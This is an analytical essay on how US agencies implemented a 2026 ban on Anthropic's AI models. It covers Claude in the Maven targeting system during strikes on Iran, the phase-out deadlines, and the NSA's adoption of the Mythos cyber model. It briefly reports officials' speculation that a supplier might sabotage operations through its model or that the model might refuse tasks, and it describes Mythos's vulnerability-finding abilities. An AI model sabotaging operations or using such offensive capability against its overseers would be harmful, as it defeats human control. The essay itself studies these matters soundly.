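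Intelligence analysts work under some conditions similar to those of Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats, although they fall outside his definition because they do not deal with the public. Their supervisors can see the finished report more easily than the steps that led to it, and their deadlines stay the same when they lose a tool.

The analogy does not extend to access, because a network administrator can switch off a program, while a police chief cannot remove an officer's judgement. On a classified network, an analyst generally cannot restore a model that the administrator has removed. Lipsky's mechanism should therefore be strongest on unclassified networks and personal devices, where anyone with a browser can reach a commercial chatbot.

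*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky paid too little attention to managers, who have a good deal of discretion themselves and shape everyone else's. Managers decide when a removal begins and which systems are removed last. They can also request a waiver, a recorded permission to depart from a rule. Adding rules does not always narrow these choices, because someone has to decide which rule applies. In March 2026, for example, a component's lawyer had to reconcile four overlapping measures against Anthropic.

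Discretion is not always a defect. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka argues that proper implementation depends on staff who can interpret vague directives and compromise between competing values. A commander who removes Claude from routine office work first and from a live operation last is using discretion in a way that a six-month phase-out was arguably meant to allow. But a commander who merely prefers Claude would act much the same for the first five months, so the two are hard to tell apart until the final month.

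### Rules that exist for outsiders

Lipsky's workers fall short of rules that somebody presumably wanted them to follow. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations also adopt many rules that barely affect their work, because outsiders expect them to. Legislators, courts, funders and the public regard certain offices, programmes and procedures as marks of a responsible organisation, and they reward whoever has them with trust and money, whatever the results. The paper gives the example of a company that needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them.

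Such rules cause problems in daily work because general rules fit particular situations badly and rules from different outsiders contradict one another. An organisation would get less done if it enforced all of them and would lose support if it dropped them. It can avoid both problems by decoupling, which means keeping a formal rule in place while daily work goes on without regard to it.

Meyer and Rowan described how organisations manage this inconsistency. They delegate the work to professionals whom managers do not watch closely. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results, so hospitals report more about patients treated than patients cured. Above all, they avoid inspections, which would put the inconsistency on record. Instead, everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan called the logic of confidence. Boards and accrediting agencies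 often cooperate because accepting the paperwork is easier than checking the work it describes. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since staff may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

A risk designation could work this way. Other suppliers learn from the announcement what happens to a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms, whether or not anyone uninstalls anything. Leaders who mainly wanted to send that message would have little reason to check whether the system had been removed, and some reason to prefer not knowing.

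The President and the Secretary announced the six-month phase-out openly, however, so it is a poor example of decoupling. It looks more like two cruder solutions that Meyer and Rowan also listed, in which an organisation either admits that its rules do not suit its work or promises that they will after a reform. Admitting this undermines the rules, while promising reform makes the present arrangement look illegitimate. Michael was in roughly this position when he had to explain the delay on television.

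Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory with six propositions and suggested ways to test them, but reported no measurements of their own. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, found that many later researchers had reversed cause and effect in the theory's companion claim about why organisations come to resemble one another. Decoupling is also easy to see everywhere in hindsight, because any broken rule can look like one that nobody meant to keep. Showing it requires evidence that leaders avoided finding out whether the rule was followed.

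Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, a gap between formal rules and actual practice, mostly where outsiders cannot easily judge an organisation's output, as in schools and government bureaucracies. They expected close control where outsiders can judge it. Intelligence work is hard to judge, but a managed network's logs usually record whether a computer has contacted a particular model. In many cases, leaders who do not know whether a ban is working have not asked for those logs.

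### Clear orders and contested orders

Each of these accounts seems right about some orders and wrong about others. In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), Richard Matland tried to identify which orders each account fits. The field had split between scholars who started from the decision at the top and those who started from the staff at the bottom. Matland proposed that the better starting point depends on how ambiguous a policy's goals or means are and how much conflict the policy causes. Conflict in this sense requires more than one organisation with a stake in the policy, and incompatible views. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) sets out the four resulting types and what decides the outcome in each. The examples in the table come from *Understanding the implementation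 of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*.

| Ambiguity | Conflict | Type of implementation | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative | Whether the centre has the information, resources and sanctions it needs | Eradicating smallpox |
| Low | High | Political | Who has more power | Public transit |
| High | Low | Experimental | Which people happen to take part at each site | Head Start, a US programme for young children |
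| High | High | Symbolic | The strength of local coalitions | Youth employment agencies |

The measures against Anthropic fall into different rows for different people. A civilian agency that used Claude for drafting had a clear instruction from the President and little reason to resist it, so the model predicts quick and uniform removal. A command in the middle of a war had an equally clear deadline but a strong interest in missing it. The result there should depend on power, although compliance with such a clear order is fairly easy to monitor. Contractors who read Hegseth's post could not tell what it covered and had a great deal to lose.

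People at the top can misjudge how clear their orders are. Garashi and colleagues interviewed 56 people who were implementing drug-safety rules in Kuwait, Jordan and Oman. In Kuwait, all five staff of the national centre thought the policy's goals and means were clear, but many of the company employees who had to follow it disagreed. Jordan and Oman had less ambiguity, which Garashi and colleagues attributed to guidance from decision-makers, training, and a plan with a timetable and monitoring. The President's post had something like a timetable, but no guidance, training or monitoring.

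*Toward a framework of ambiguity*, a study of Chinese health care, identified five ways staff respond to an unclear order: asking for clarification, complying anyway, avoiding the task, ignoring it and openly confronting the problem. Staff tended to ignore tasks that they thought inessential or that nobody monitored, and saved their effort for those that were enforced. Ignoring a memo usually leaves no written record, unlike asking for clarification, so it is harder to trace inside an agency.

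Vagueness also helps people who oppose an order on principle. When the Supreme Court told school districts in 1955 to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", many in the South took the phrase as permission to delay for years. Leaders may accept vagueness to avoid conflict, since a precise order shows each unit what it is about to lose.

One weakness of Matland's scheme for prediction is that he treated ambiguity and conflict as matters of degree, with no point at which one type turns into another. An analyst who already knows how an order turned out can nearly always find a type that fits it, so the classification tests the scheme only if the analyst makes it before knowing the outcome.

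### A simple rule for a single unit

These theories describe organisations but explain less about why one unit keeps a system while a neighbouring unit drops it. A simple inequality helps, though the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Let *V* be the system's advantage over the next best one and *C* the cost of switching, including retraining staff and retesting software. Let *p* be the chance of a penalty for keeping the system and *S* the size of that penalty, in the same units as *V* and *C*. The unit keeps the system if *V* + *C* is greater than *p* × *S*.

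With *V* = 10, *C* = 5, *p* = 0.2 and *S* = 50, the unit keeps the system because *V* + *C* is 15 and the expected penalty, *pS*, is 10. If a close substitute appears and *V* falls to 2, *V* + *C* falls to 7 and the unit switches. Better detection can also make it switch. With the other values as they were at first, the unit switches once *p* passes 0.3. At *p* = 0.4, for example, the expected penalty is 20.

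The chance of a penalty, *p*, is the chance that somebody notices a violation multiplied by the chance that somebody then punishes it. A *p* of 0.2 could mean that inspectors notice 80% of violations and superiors punish a quarter of those. Perfect detection would then raise *p* only to 0.25, and the unit would still keep the system. On a network that already records everything, more monitoring may accomplish very little, and superiors' willingness to punish a successful commander may matter much more.

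If the unit does not yet have the system, *C* drops out of the calculation because there is nothing to switch away from. The unit instead pays to install and test the new product. At the original values, the advantage and the expected penalty are both 10, so any installation cost would make adoption a net loss. Adopting a banned system can therefore be a bad choice even at values that make keeping one an easy choice. An agency that adopts one anyway must see an unusually large advantage or have reason to think that no penalty will follow.

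The inequality leaves out conflicting orders from above. Given Hegseth's 30-day goal for adopting new models, a unit could also get into trouble for falling behind. Suppose the expected penalty for that is 4. The unit with a close substitute, which was about to switch, now compares 11 with 10 and stays. *Policy Divergence in Implementation* makes the related argument that conflict among the decisive legislators reinforces the effect of an agency's own preferences. Extending this to a Secretary and his deputies is a guess, but a plausible one. Someone with two contradictory orders can choose which to obey and can usually cite a document to justify the choice.

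The rule also doesn't account for whether staff believe the label. Staff who believed the warning would add the harm they expected from the product to the penalty side, even if no inspector ever came. In the original example, an expected harm of 6 is enough to make the unit switch, because it raises the penalty side to 16, above the 15 on the other side. Staff who regard the designation as punishment for a contract dispute will put the expected harm near zero, and Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August gave them good grounds for doing so. Once a designation has lost its credibility, compliance depends entirely on enforcement.

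An inequality built only on advantages and penalties will also tend to predict too much disobedience, because soldiers and civil servants often obey lawful orders that they think foolish and that nobody will check. This bias is probably stronger in a military hierarchy than in the offices that Lipsky studied.

### Predictions that the cases can test

All of these explanations are consistent with some people continuing to use Claude, but each implies different additional evidence.

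| Observation | Explanation it supports | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Use continues until the deadline and then stops | High switching costs, or a slow chain of agreements | Decoupling |
| Use continues after the deadline under written waivers | High switching costs that leaders accept | Decoupling; discretion at the bottom |
| Use continues after the deadline, and nobody audits or punishes it | Decoupling | A clear order with strong enforcement |
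| Units switch soon after a good substitute arrives, although enforcement has not changed | The decision rule | Disbelief in the label as the main cause |
| Staff turn to personal accounts after administrators block the product | Discretion at the bottom | Decoupling by leaders |
| A component buys a new product from the banned supplier through its normal approvals | Mixed orders, or consent from above | Discretion at the bottom; switching costs |

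The timing of a switch is probably the most useful of these clues, because outsiders can sometimes find out when a substitute became available and when the agency stopped using the original system. If an agency keeps a system that its operations already depend on, the evidence should match the first two rows. If it adopts a system that has no equal, the evidence should match the last row, and the paperwork should trace the decision to a named person higher up. The decision rule also implies that bans on suppliers have worked mainly where buyers had a close substitute or were likely to be penalised, and that the severity of the official warning made less difference.

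Waivers are the hardest evidence to interpret because agencies can classify them. The absence of a published waiver therefore does not show that a unit acted without permission, and outsiders cannot tell a command with a secret waiver from one that ignored the order.

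## Keeping a system that operations already depend on

The best-documented military use of Claude after the ban was in the Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, a day after President Trump and Secretary Hegseth announced the ban. American planners used Maven from the first day of the war, and Claude was its only large language model.

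### What Maven does and where Claude fitted in

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its early software helped analysts review large amounts of video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System, which came out of this work, reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, about 80,000 people were using it a year later.

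CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven as a shared map that combines intelligence from many sources. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. A user can pick a target, compare the forces that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and had to move detections between them by hand.

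In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. A headquarters that has come to rely on Maven for results like these cannot easily return to its old way of working, but the Pentagon never planned to give up Maven.

Claude was added later. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to classified networks through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to the rest of the software. The platform lets users question the system in ordinary language, analyse uploaded documents, and build assistants and small programs without writing code. According to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Claude was mainly used to go through large numbers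 of intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns.

Estimates of how much the Pentagon would lose without Claude vary widely. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, whose parts for combining data and assessing bomb damage are older than any large language model. On this account, Claude did not recommend targets directly but helped the other modules work together and made them easier to operate.

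The fivefold figure comes from one unnamed person and has no published method, so it deserves little weight. Defense One's account is more persuasive about the software's design than about its users. Maven could run without it, but analysts who had organised their work around Claude would be slower for a while. Under the decision rule, the difficulty of switching may have mattered more than Claude's advantage over the next best model.

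### Reports of its use in Iran

The US military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude in it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Palantir's system also recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that, according to two of the Post's sources, most of the military used Maven with Claude every day.

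Officials were slower to confirm this. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke only of "a variety of advanced AI tools". On 4 March Reuters could not establish whether the military had used Maven in the strikes. But Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Stanley discussed how long it would take to move off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran. That comes close to an official confirmation that the products were used there, and their use is no longer in serious doubt.

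Claude's contribution is much harder to establish. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while RTÉ's experts put it at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Neither comparison separates the effect of the language model from that of the computer vision or the number of aircraft and missiles available.

The war also exposed a danger unrelated to the designation. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. Pentagon investigators found in a preliminary inquiry that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners produce targets faster than they could check them, a problem that replacing Claude with another model would not solve.

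### The order to remove it

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the removal memorandum on 6 March, although the US District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to 5 March. She told components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and from the lists and online markets through which units buy technology. Senior leaders received the order on 9 March. That same day, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, even though the order required removing the platform's only language model.

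Davies wanted Claude removed from the most critical systems first. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, gives nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence as examples. That order makes sense if the software is dangerous, because a failure in those systems would do the most harm. It makes less sense as a way to manage the disruption of switching, because a badly tested replacement would also do the most harm there.

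The ban also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify the contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline.

A component could ask to keep Claude past the deadline, but only Davies could approve the request. She would consider one "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The component also had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because contractors would struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether Davies granted any.

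The deadline then moved, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) discovered from a second memorandum.

| Date of order | Issued by | Removal due by |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Secretary Hegseth, in his post | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | 1 September |

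Davies's two memoranda are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon did not explain the change, but Judge Lin's injunction took effect on the same day, 2 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The phrase probably disappeared because an order that reads like a routine change of supplier, which the injunction still allowed, would have been easier to defend in court.

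Offices further down the chain also used up some of the time allowed. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, after seven of the roughly 26 weeks had passed. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, 98 days after the second memorandum, and asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the deadline from this letter had 54 days left to comply. Each office needed time to write its own version of the order, and nobody in the chain seems to have opposed the ban.

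Contractors also had trouble finding where they used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that an application it licenses sends requests to an Anthropic model. Some firms did not wait for instructions. McNamee reported in March that defence technology companies were dropping Claude while the military went on using it. Hegseth's post barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic "effective immediately", but Palantir's main military product needed Claude until a replacement was in place.

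### Why replacement took months

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one AI model for another takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that the swap is simple. Nearly all the delay comes from what has to happen before and after it.

A replacement model needs approval before it can run on a classified network. Palantir's commercial customers can choose among several language models, but few models were approved for the classified networks on which Maven runs. Emil Michael said that he could not "turn on a few other models that easily". Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks within hours of the ban, but the agreement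 did not by itself give analysts a working model. In mid-March Stanley expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition.

Palantir then had to repair what it had built around Claude. Two sources in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) said Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A prompt is a written instruction, and developers adjust its wording until a particular model reliably gives the answer they need. Another model given the same prompt might leave out a field or arrange a list of coordinates differently, which would make the next program fail. Palantir says its software works with any model, which may be true of the platform even if many of its workflows were written for Claude.

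Testing comes next, as it did with each version of Claude. A good overall score does not show that a particular workflow still works, so somebody also has to check the important workflows individually. In a targeting system, some errors, such as a wrong coordinate, may look normal on the screen.

The people using the system need the longest to adjust. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and analysts who had used Claude for months knew which answers needed a second look. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She expects the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, to be slightly higher at first. The change most affects the staff who used Claude best, because they had built the most elaborate workflows around it. These problems are a good reason not to change models abruptly during a bombing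 campaign, even if the replacement were better.

Some resistance came down to personal preference. DIGIT cites a Reuters report that Pentagon workers, including IT staff, were reluctant to switch because they thought Claude was better. One IT contractor complained that xAI's model, Grok, gave inconsistent answers. Users often dislike new software at first and then get used to it, so these complaints are weak evidence that the alternatives were inadequate.

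The difficulties were real, but not every system seems to have needed six months. Michael said on 10 September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". If that means at least two months, Palantir finished by about 10 July. By Stanley's estimate, the transition could not have begun before mid-April, so it took at most about twelve weeks. That is fast for a classified system with tens of thousands of users, and suggests that the main barrier in March was a lack of approved alternatives.

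### How the phase-out ended

By early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Three months later, Michael told a defence industry conference that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

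Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Staff had told Reuters the opposite in March. The two accounts could both be accurate, since the models had changed since then, but Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and had good reason to call the change a success. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

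His 90% is hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. It could be systems, users or requests, and each might give a very different figure. If Maven accounted for most of the use, moving that one platform could produce a figure near 90% while dozens of smaller systems still ran Claude.

In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a 12 October article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, summarises the BBC report of this statement. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including for operations against Iran. A former defence official said that such tools are "not plug and play" and that removing them after integration is painful.

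If these sources are right, some use continued past the 29 September deadline. That use may have been outside Maven, since Claude was also in other intelligence and data systems, and Michael had acknowledged that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move. But if the BBC's sources meant Maven itself, either they were wrong or Michael was. Neither account is strong enough to settle this, because Michael was an interested official giving an informal estimate and the BBC's sources were anonymous.

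### The Marine Corps and Central Command

The Marine Corps, by contrast, decided from the start not to use Claude in Maven. Colonel Arlon Smith, the director of Project Dynamis, a programme to modernise the Corps's command and control, said so on 20 March. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote his reason, which was that the department had "recently issued guidance that we're not going to be using Claude AI models". He probably meant Davies's memorandum, which at that point gave the Corps until 2 September.

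Central Command was under the same order and used the same contractor's platform, but it was relying on that platform to fight a war. Its planners would have had to give up a working tool in the middle of operations, with no approved substitute. The Marine Corps was deciding what to use in future. A service mainly trains and equips forces, and it would have gained little by teaching Marines to use a model that had less than six months left, so even an officer who thought Claude was the best model available had good reason to wait for the next one.

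Smith cited the order and did not mention the risk, so nothing in his remarks suggests that the Marines were more worried about sabotage. He may also have understood the order as a simple ban rather than a phase-out, in which case the Corps went further than it had to. The evidence for the contrast is also limited, because it comes from one interview and nobody has reported what individual Marines were using. Marines assigned to Central Command would presumably have used whatever was in its version of Maven.

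The civilian agencies are a better test of how hard it is to switch because there were more of them and the court record shows what they did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on 27 February, the day of the President's post. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Switching was more complicated at some agencies, such as the Department of Health and Human Services, which told staff on 2 March to work out what depended on Claude. But where people used Claude mainly as a chatbot, an administrator could block it in an afternoon.

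Restoring it was also easy. On 3 April, a day after the injunction took effect, the General Services Administration announced that it was making Anthropic's models available again. An agency that can drop a product in a day and restore it in another gives up little by obeying. But most civilian agencies also had no six-month allowance, so their quick removals do not show whether low dependence or the lack of permission to delay mattered more. The Marine Corps is a more useful case for separating the two, because it had the same permission as Central Command and did not use it.

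### Whether an authorised phase-out can break the ban

For most of 2026, the military was following a timetable rather than ignoring its own ban.

Hegseth had promised "no more than six months", and Davies's second deadline was 33 days later than that. But by then the injunction had suspended Hegseth's post, and the remaining designation, under Section 4713, set no date for removing installed software. The Pentagon could therefore lawfully set its own deadline and extend it whenever officials chose. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September, four days before the final deadline, so the Pentagon had little legal reason to extend it again.

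Early October is the only period in which the reported use could have been a breach. An exemption from Davies would have made it lawful. Operations against Iran could plausibly count as mission-critical, but the other condition, that no viable alternative existed, is harder to meet. Michael had just said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT, so an exemption for Maven would have been difficult to justify. It would have been easier to justify for a smaller system without a tested replacement. Newtalk attributes the overrun to the difficulty of integration, which fits a smaller system of that kind better than Maven. If there was no exemption, the military was at most 13 days past the deadline when the Newtalk article was published.

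The timetable does not resolve the complaint that the Pentagon contradicted itself. Davies warned in her March memorandum of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", and the military then used the product in a war. Whether that was reckless depends on which danger is meant. If Anthropic might interfere during an operation, as Michael first theorized, a war was the worst possible time to keep using Claude. If the danger lay in a future version, as the government later theorized, it would be reasonable to keep the installed version and refuse new ones. If the concern was that Claude might refuse a task, experienced users already had a fair idea of what it would refuse.

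The phase-out therefore fits the government's later explanations much better than its first one. One could test this by checking whether the Pentagon installed any new version of Claude after March, since officials who seriously feared a poisoned update would have stopped updating the software on the day of the designation.

The record also shows little sign of decoupling, since officials tried to find out who was complying. The Pentagon set up a website for reporting compliance, and the Air Force Research Laboratory made its contractors search their systems for Anthropic's products. Both relied on self-reporting, which misses whatever people fail to find or choose not to mention. Even so, they produced evidence of non-compliance that indifferent leaders would have preferred not to have.

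## Adopting a system that has no equal

A phase-out timetable explains most of the military's use of Claude in 2026, but the NSA was not already using Mythos when Anthropic announced the model in April. Someone at the NSA or above it had to decide to adopt a new product from a blacklisted company.

### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Mythos Preview, the first version, is a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find faults in software and work out how to exploit them. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in testing, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. These included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the player breaks into a prepared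 system to retrieve hidden text, and was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, Anthropic said that Mythos could enable people without expertise to create sophisticated attacks.

These figures measure skill under test conditions. Each capture-the-flag task has a solution by design, and a count of flaws does not show how many an attacker could use. But the NSA had more reason than most agencies to want the model, because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and unknown flaws matter to both jobs.

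Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. It offered the model to around 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, and named only 12 of them. One source in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (19 April) said the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations. Most of the organisations with access were searching their own systems for exploitable flaws. The NSA's British counterparts said they could use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute.

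The White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that had access to the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were worried about security, and some, including the AI adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The Next Web suspected that the government wanted to keep the model's abilities for itself through the NSA. That is a guess, but new customers do compete with existing ones when capacity is short. Anthropic later expanded the programme anyway, to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

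Access to Mythos did not follow the designation. An agency inside the department that had blacklisted Anthropic reportedly had the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, still had no access on 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Hegseth's determination did not apply to CISA, and Judge Lin's injunction had freed civilian agencies to use Anthropic's models almost four weeks earlier. Anthropic had also briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. The administration's cuts to CISA over the past year may have slowed it down, but Axios could not establish this.

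### How strong the evidence is

Two anonymous sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos, and one of them said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters repeated Axios's report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, but could not immediately verify it. In April, this evidence made the NSA's use seem likely, but the wider use was little more than a rumour.

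The evidence that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos then became much stronger. Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, did not deny it. ThreatCluster's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Anthropic's Mythos Remains a Supply Chain Risk*, a summary of trade press reports, says he insisted that any use was for analysis, not operations. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director.

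Warner's version was probably exaggerated. The Economist's defence editor wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd's description of a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An unnamed official gave a similar account in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The Next Web (2026) points out that Warner raised the tests to argue for compulsory evaluation of frontier models before release, an argument that the more modest account supports almost as well.

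Warner and the official who corrected him agreed that the tests took place. They disagreed only about the results, which affect the size of the security scare.

Reports of what else the NSA did with Mythos are less certain. TechRepublic reported that the agency used it first on its own systems, then on Microsoft's software, and then began exploring offensive operations. In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use the model. Two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. However, Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* that nobody had established whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up.

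By August, current and former officials were telling the New York Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), they said the agency was using the model to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, came closest to speaking about this on the record when he told a conference that month, "We want access to all the models," without saying which ones the agency already had.

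The NSA's use of Mythos for testing is no longer in serious doubt. Its use in live attacks is unproven, and the claim that Mythos spread more widely through the Pentagon still depends on a single source cited by Axios. Several news organisations reported the NSA's use, but they may have relied on some of the same officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be.

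Michael's distinction between analysis and operations has some merit. A security agency may reasonably examine a product that it would never install, and the NSA needed to know what an enemy with a similar model might find. But in the red-team exercise the NSA also used Mythos to study classified systems, which produced a list of their weak points. Anyone who believed that Anthropic might sabotage the military would have been reluctant to let its product compile such a list, let alone to have its engineers in the building. The exercise makes more sense if the people who approved it did not believe this.

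### Whether it really had no equal

Part of Mythos's advantage for the NSA may have been that it ran on the computers the agency already had. Intelligence agencies were short of Nvidia's newest chips, Grace Blackwell, which they needed to run current models from OpenAI and other companies, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Mythos could run on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term option for the agency's classified networks. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress still had to agree.

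In the decision rule, *V*, the system's advantage over the next best one, can be large simply because the next best one will not run on the current hardware. In that case, *V* should fall once the new chips arrive. If the NSA moves its classified work to other suppliers soon afterwards, hardware was probably the main reason for choosing Mythos. If it stays with Mythos, either the model is better or the agency's own use of it has by then made switching difficult.

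The shortage explains less about April, when the first users were more likely attracted by what Mythos could do. It applies to models installed on the government's own machines, while customers who use a model through its developer's service need no special chips. The NSA got its early access through Project Glasswing, and at least some of its later access depended on Anthropic keeping the model running.

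In a June letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 security experts from companies including Adobe and Nvidia told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the experts regularly used other models for the same work. However, they had a reason to play down the difference, because they were asking the government to lift restrictions on the Mythos models, and restrictions are harder to justify if similar tools are available elsewhere.

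Defense One notes that by August OpenAI and others had introduced models with similar abilities. Mythos may well have had no equal when the NSA started using it, but that was more doubtful several months later, when the agency was still using it.

### How the NSA got it

A purchase from a designated supplier would have needed a contracting officer's approval, but the NSA seems to have started using Mythos without a purchase. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it had extended access to Mythos to government partners and had also "committed substantial resources, at no cost to national security customers," to securing critical software. Anthropic did not name the NSA in that statement or explicitly say that Mythos itself was free. Since the NSA reportedly got the model through Project Glasswing, free or heavily subsidised access is the most natural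 reading.

When a model is supplied free, the contracting officer no longer has to agree to its adoption. In the earlier illustration, four officials had to agree to a new purchase and each did so half the time, so about 6% of purchases went ahead. With three officials, the rate rises to 12.5%. That is still low, so somebody senior probably wanted the model.

On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive. The meeting probably came too late to explain how the NSA first got Mythos, because Axios reported only two days later that the agency was using it. The next steps were also supposed to involve departments other than the Pentagon, which would leave out the NSA.

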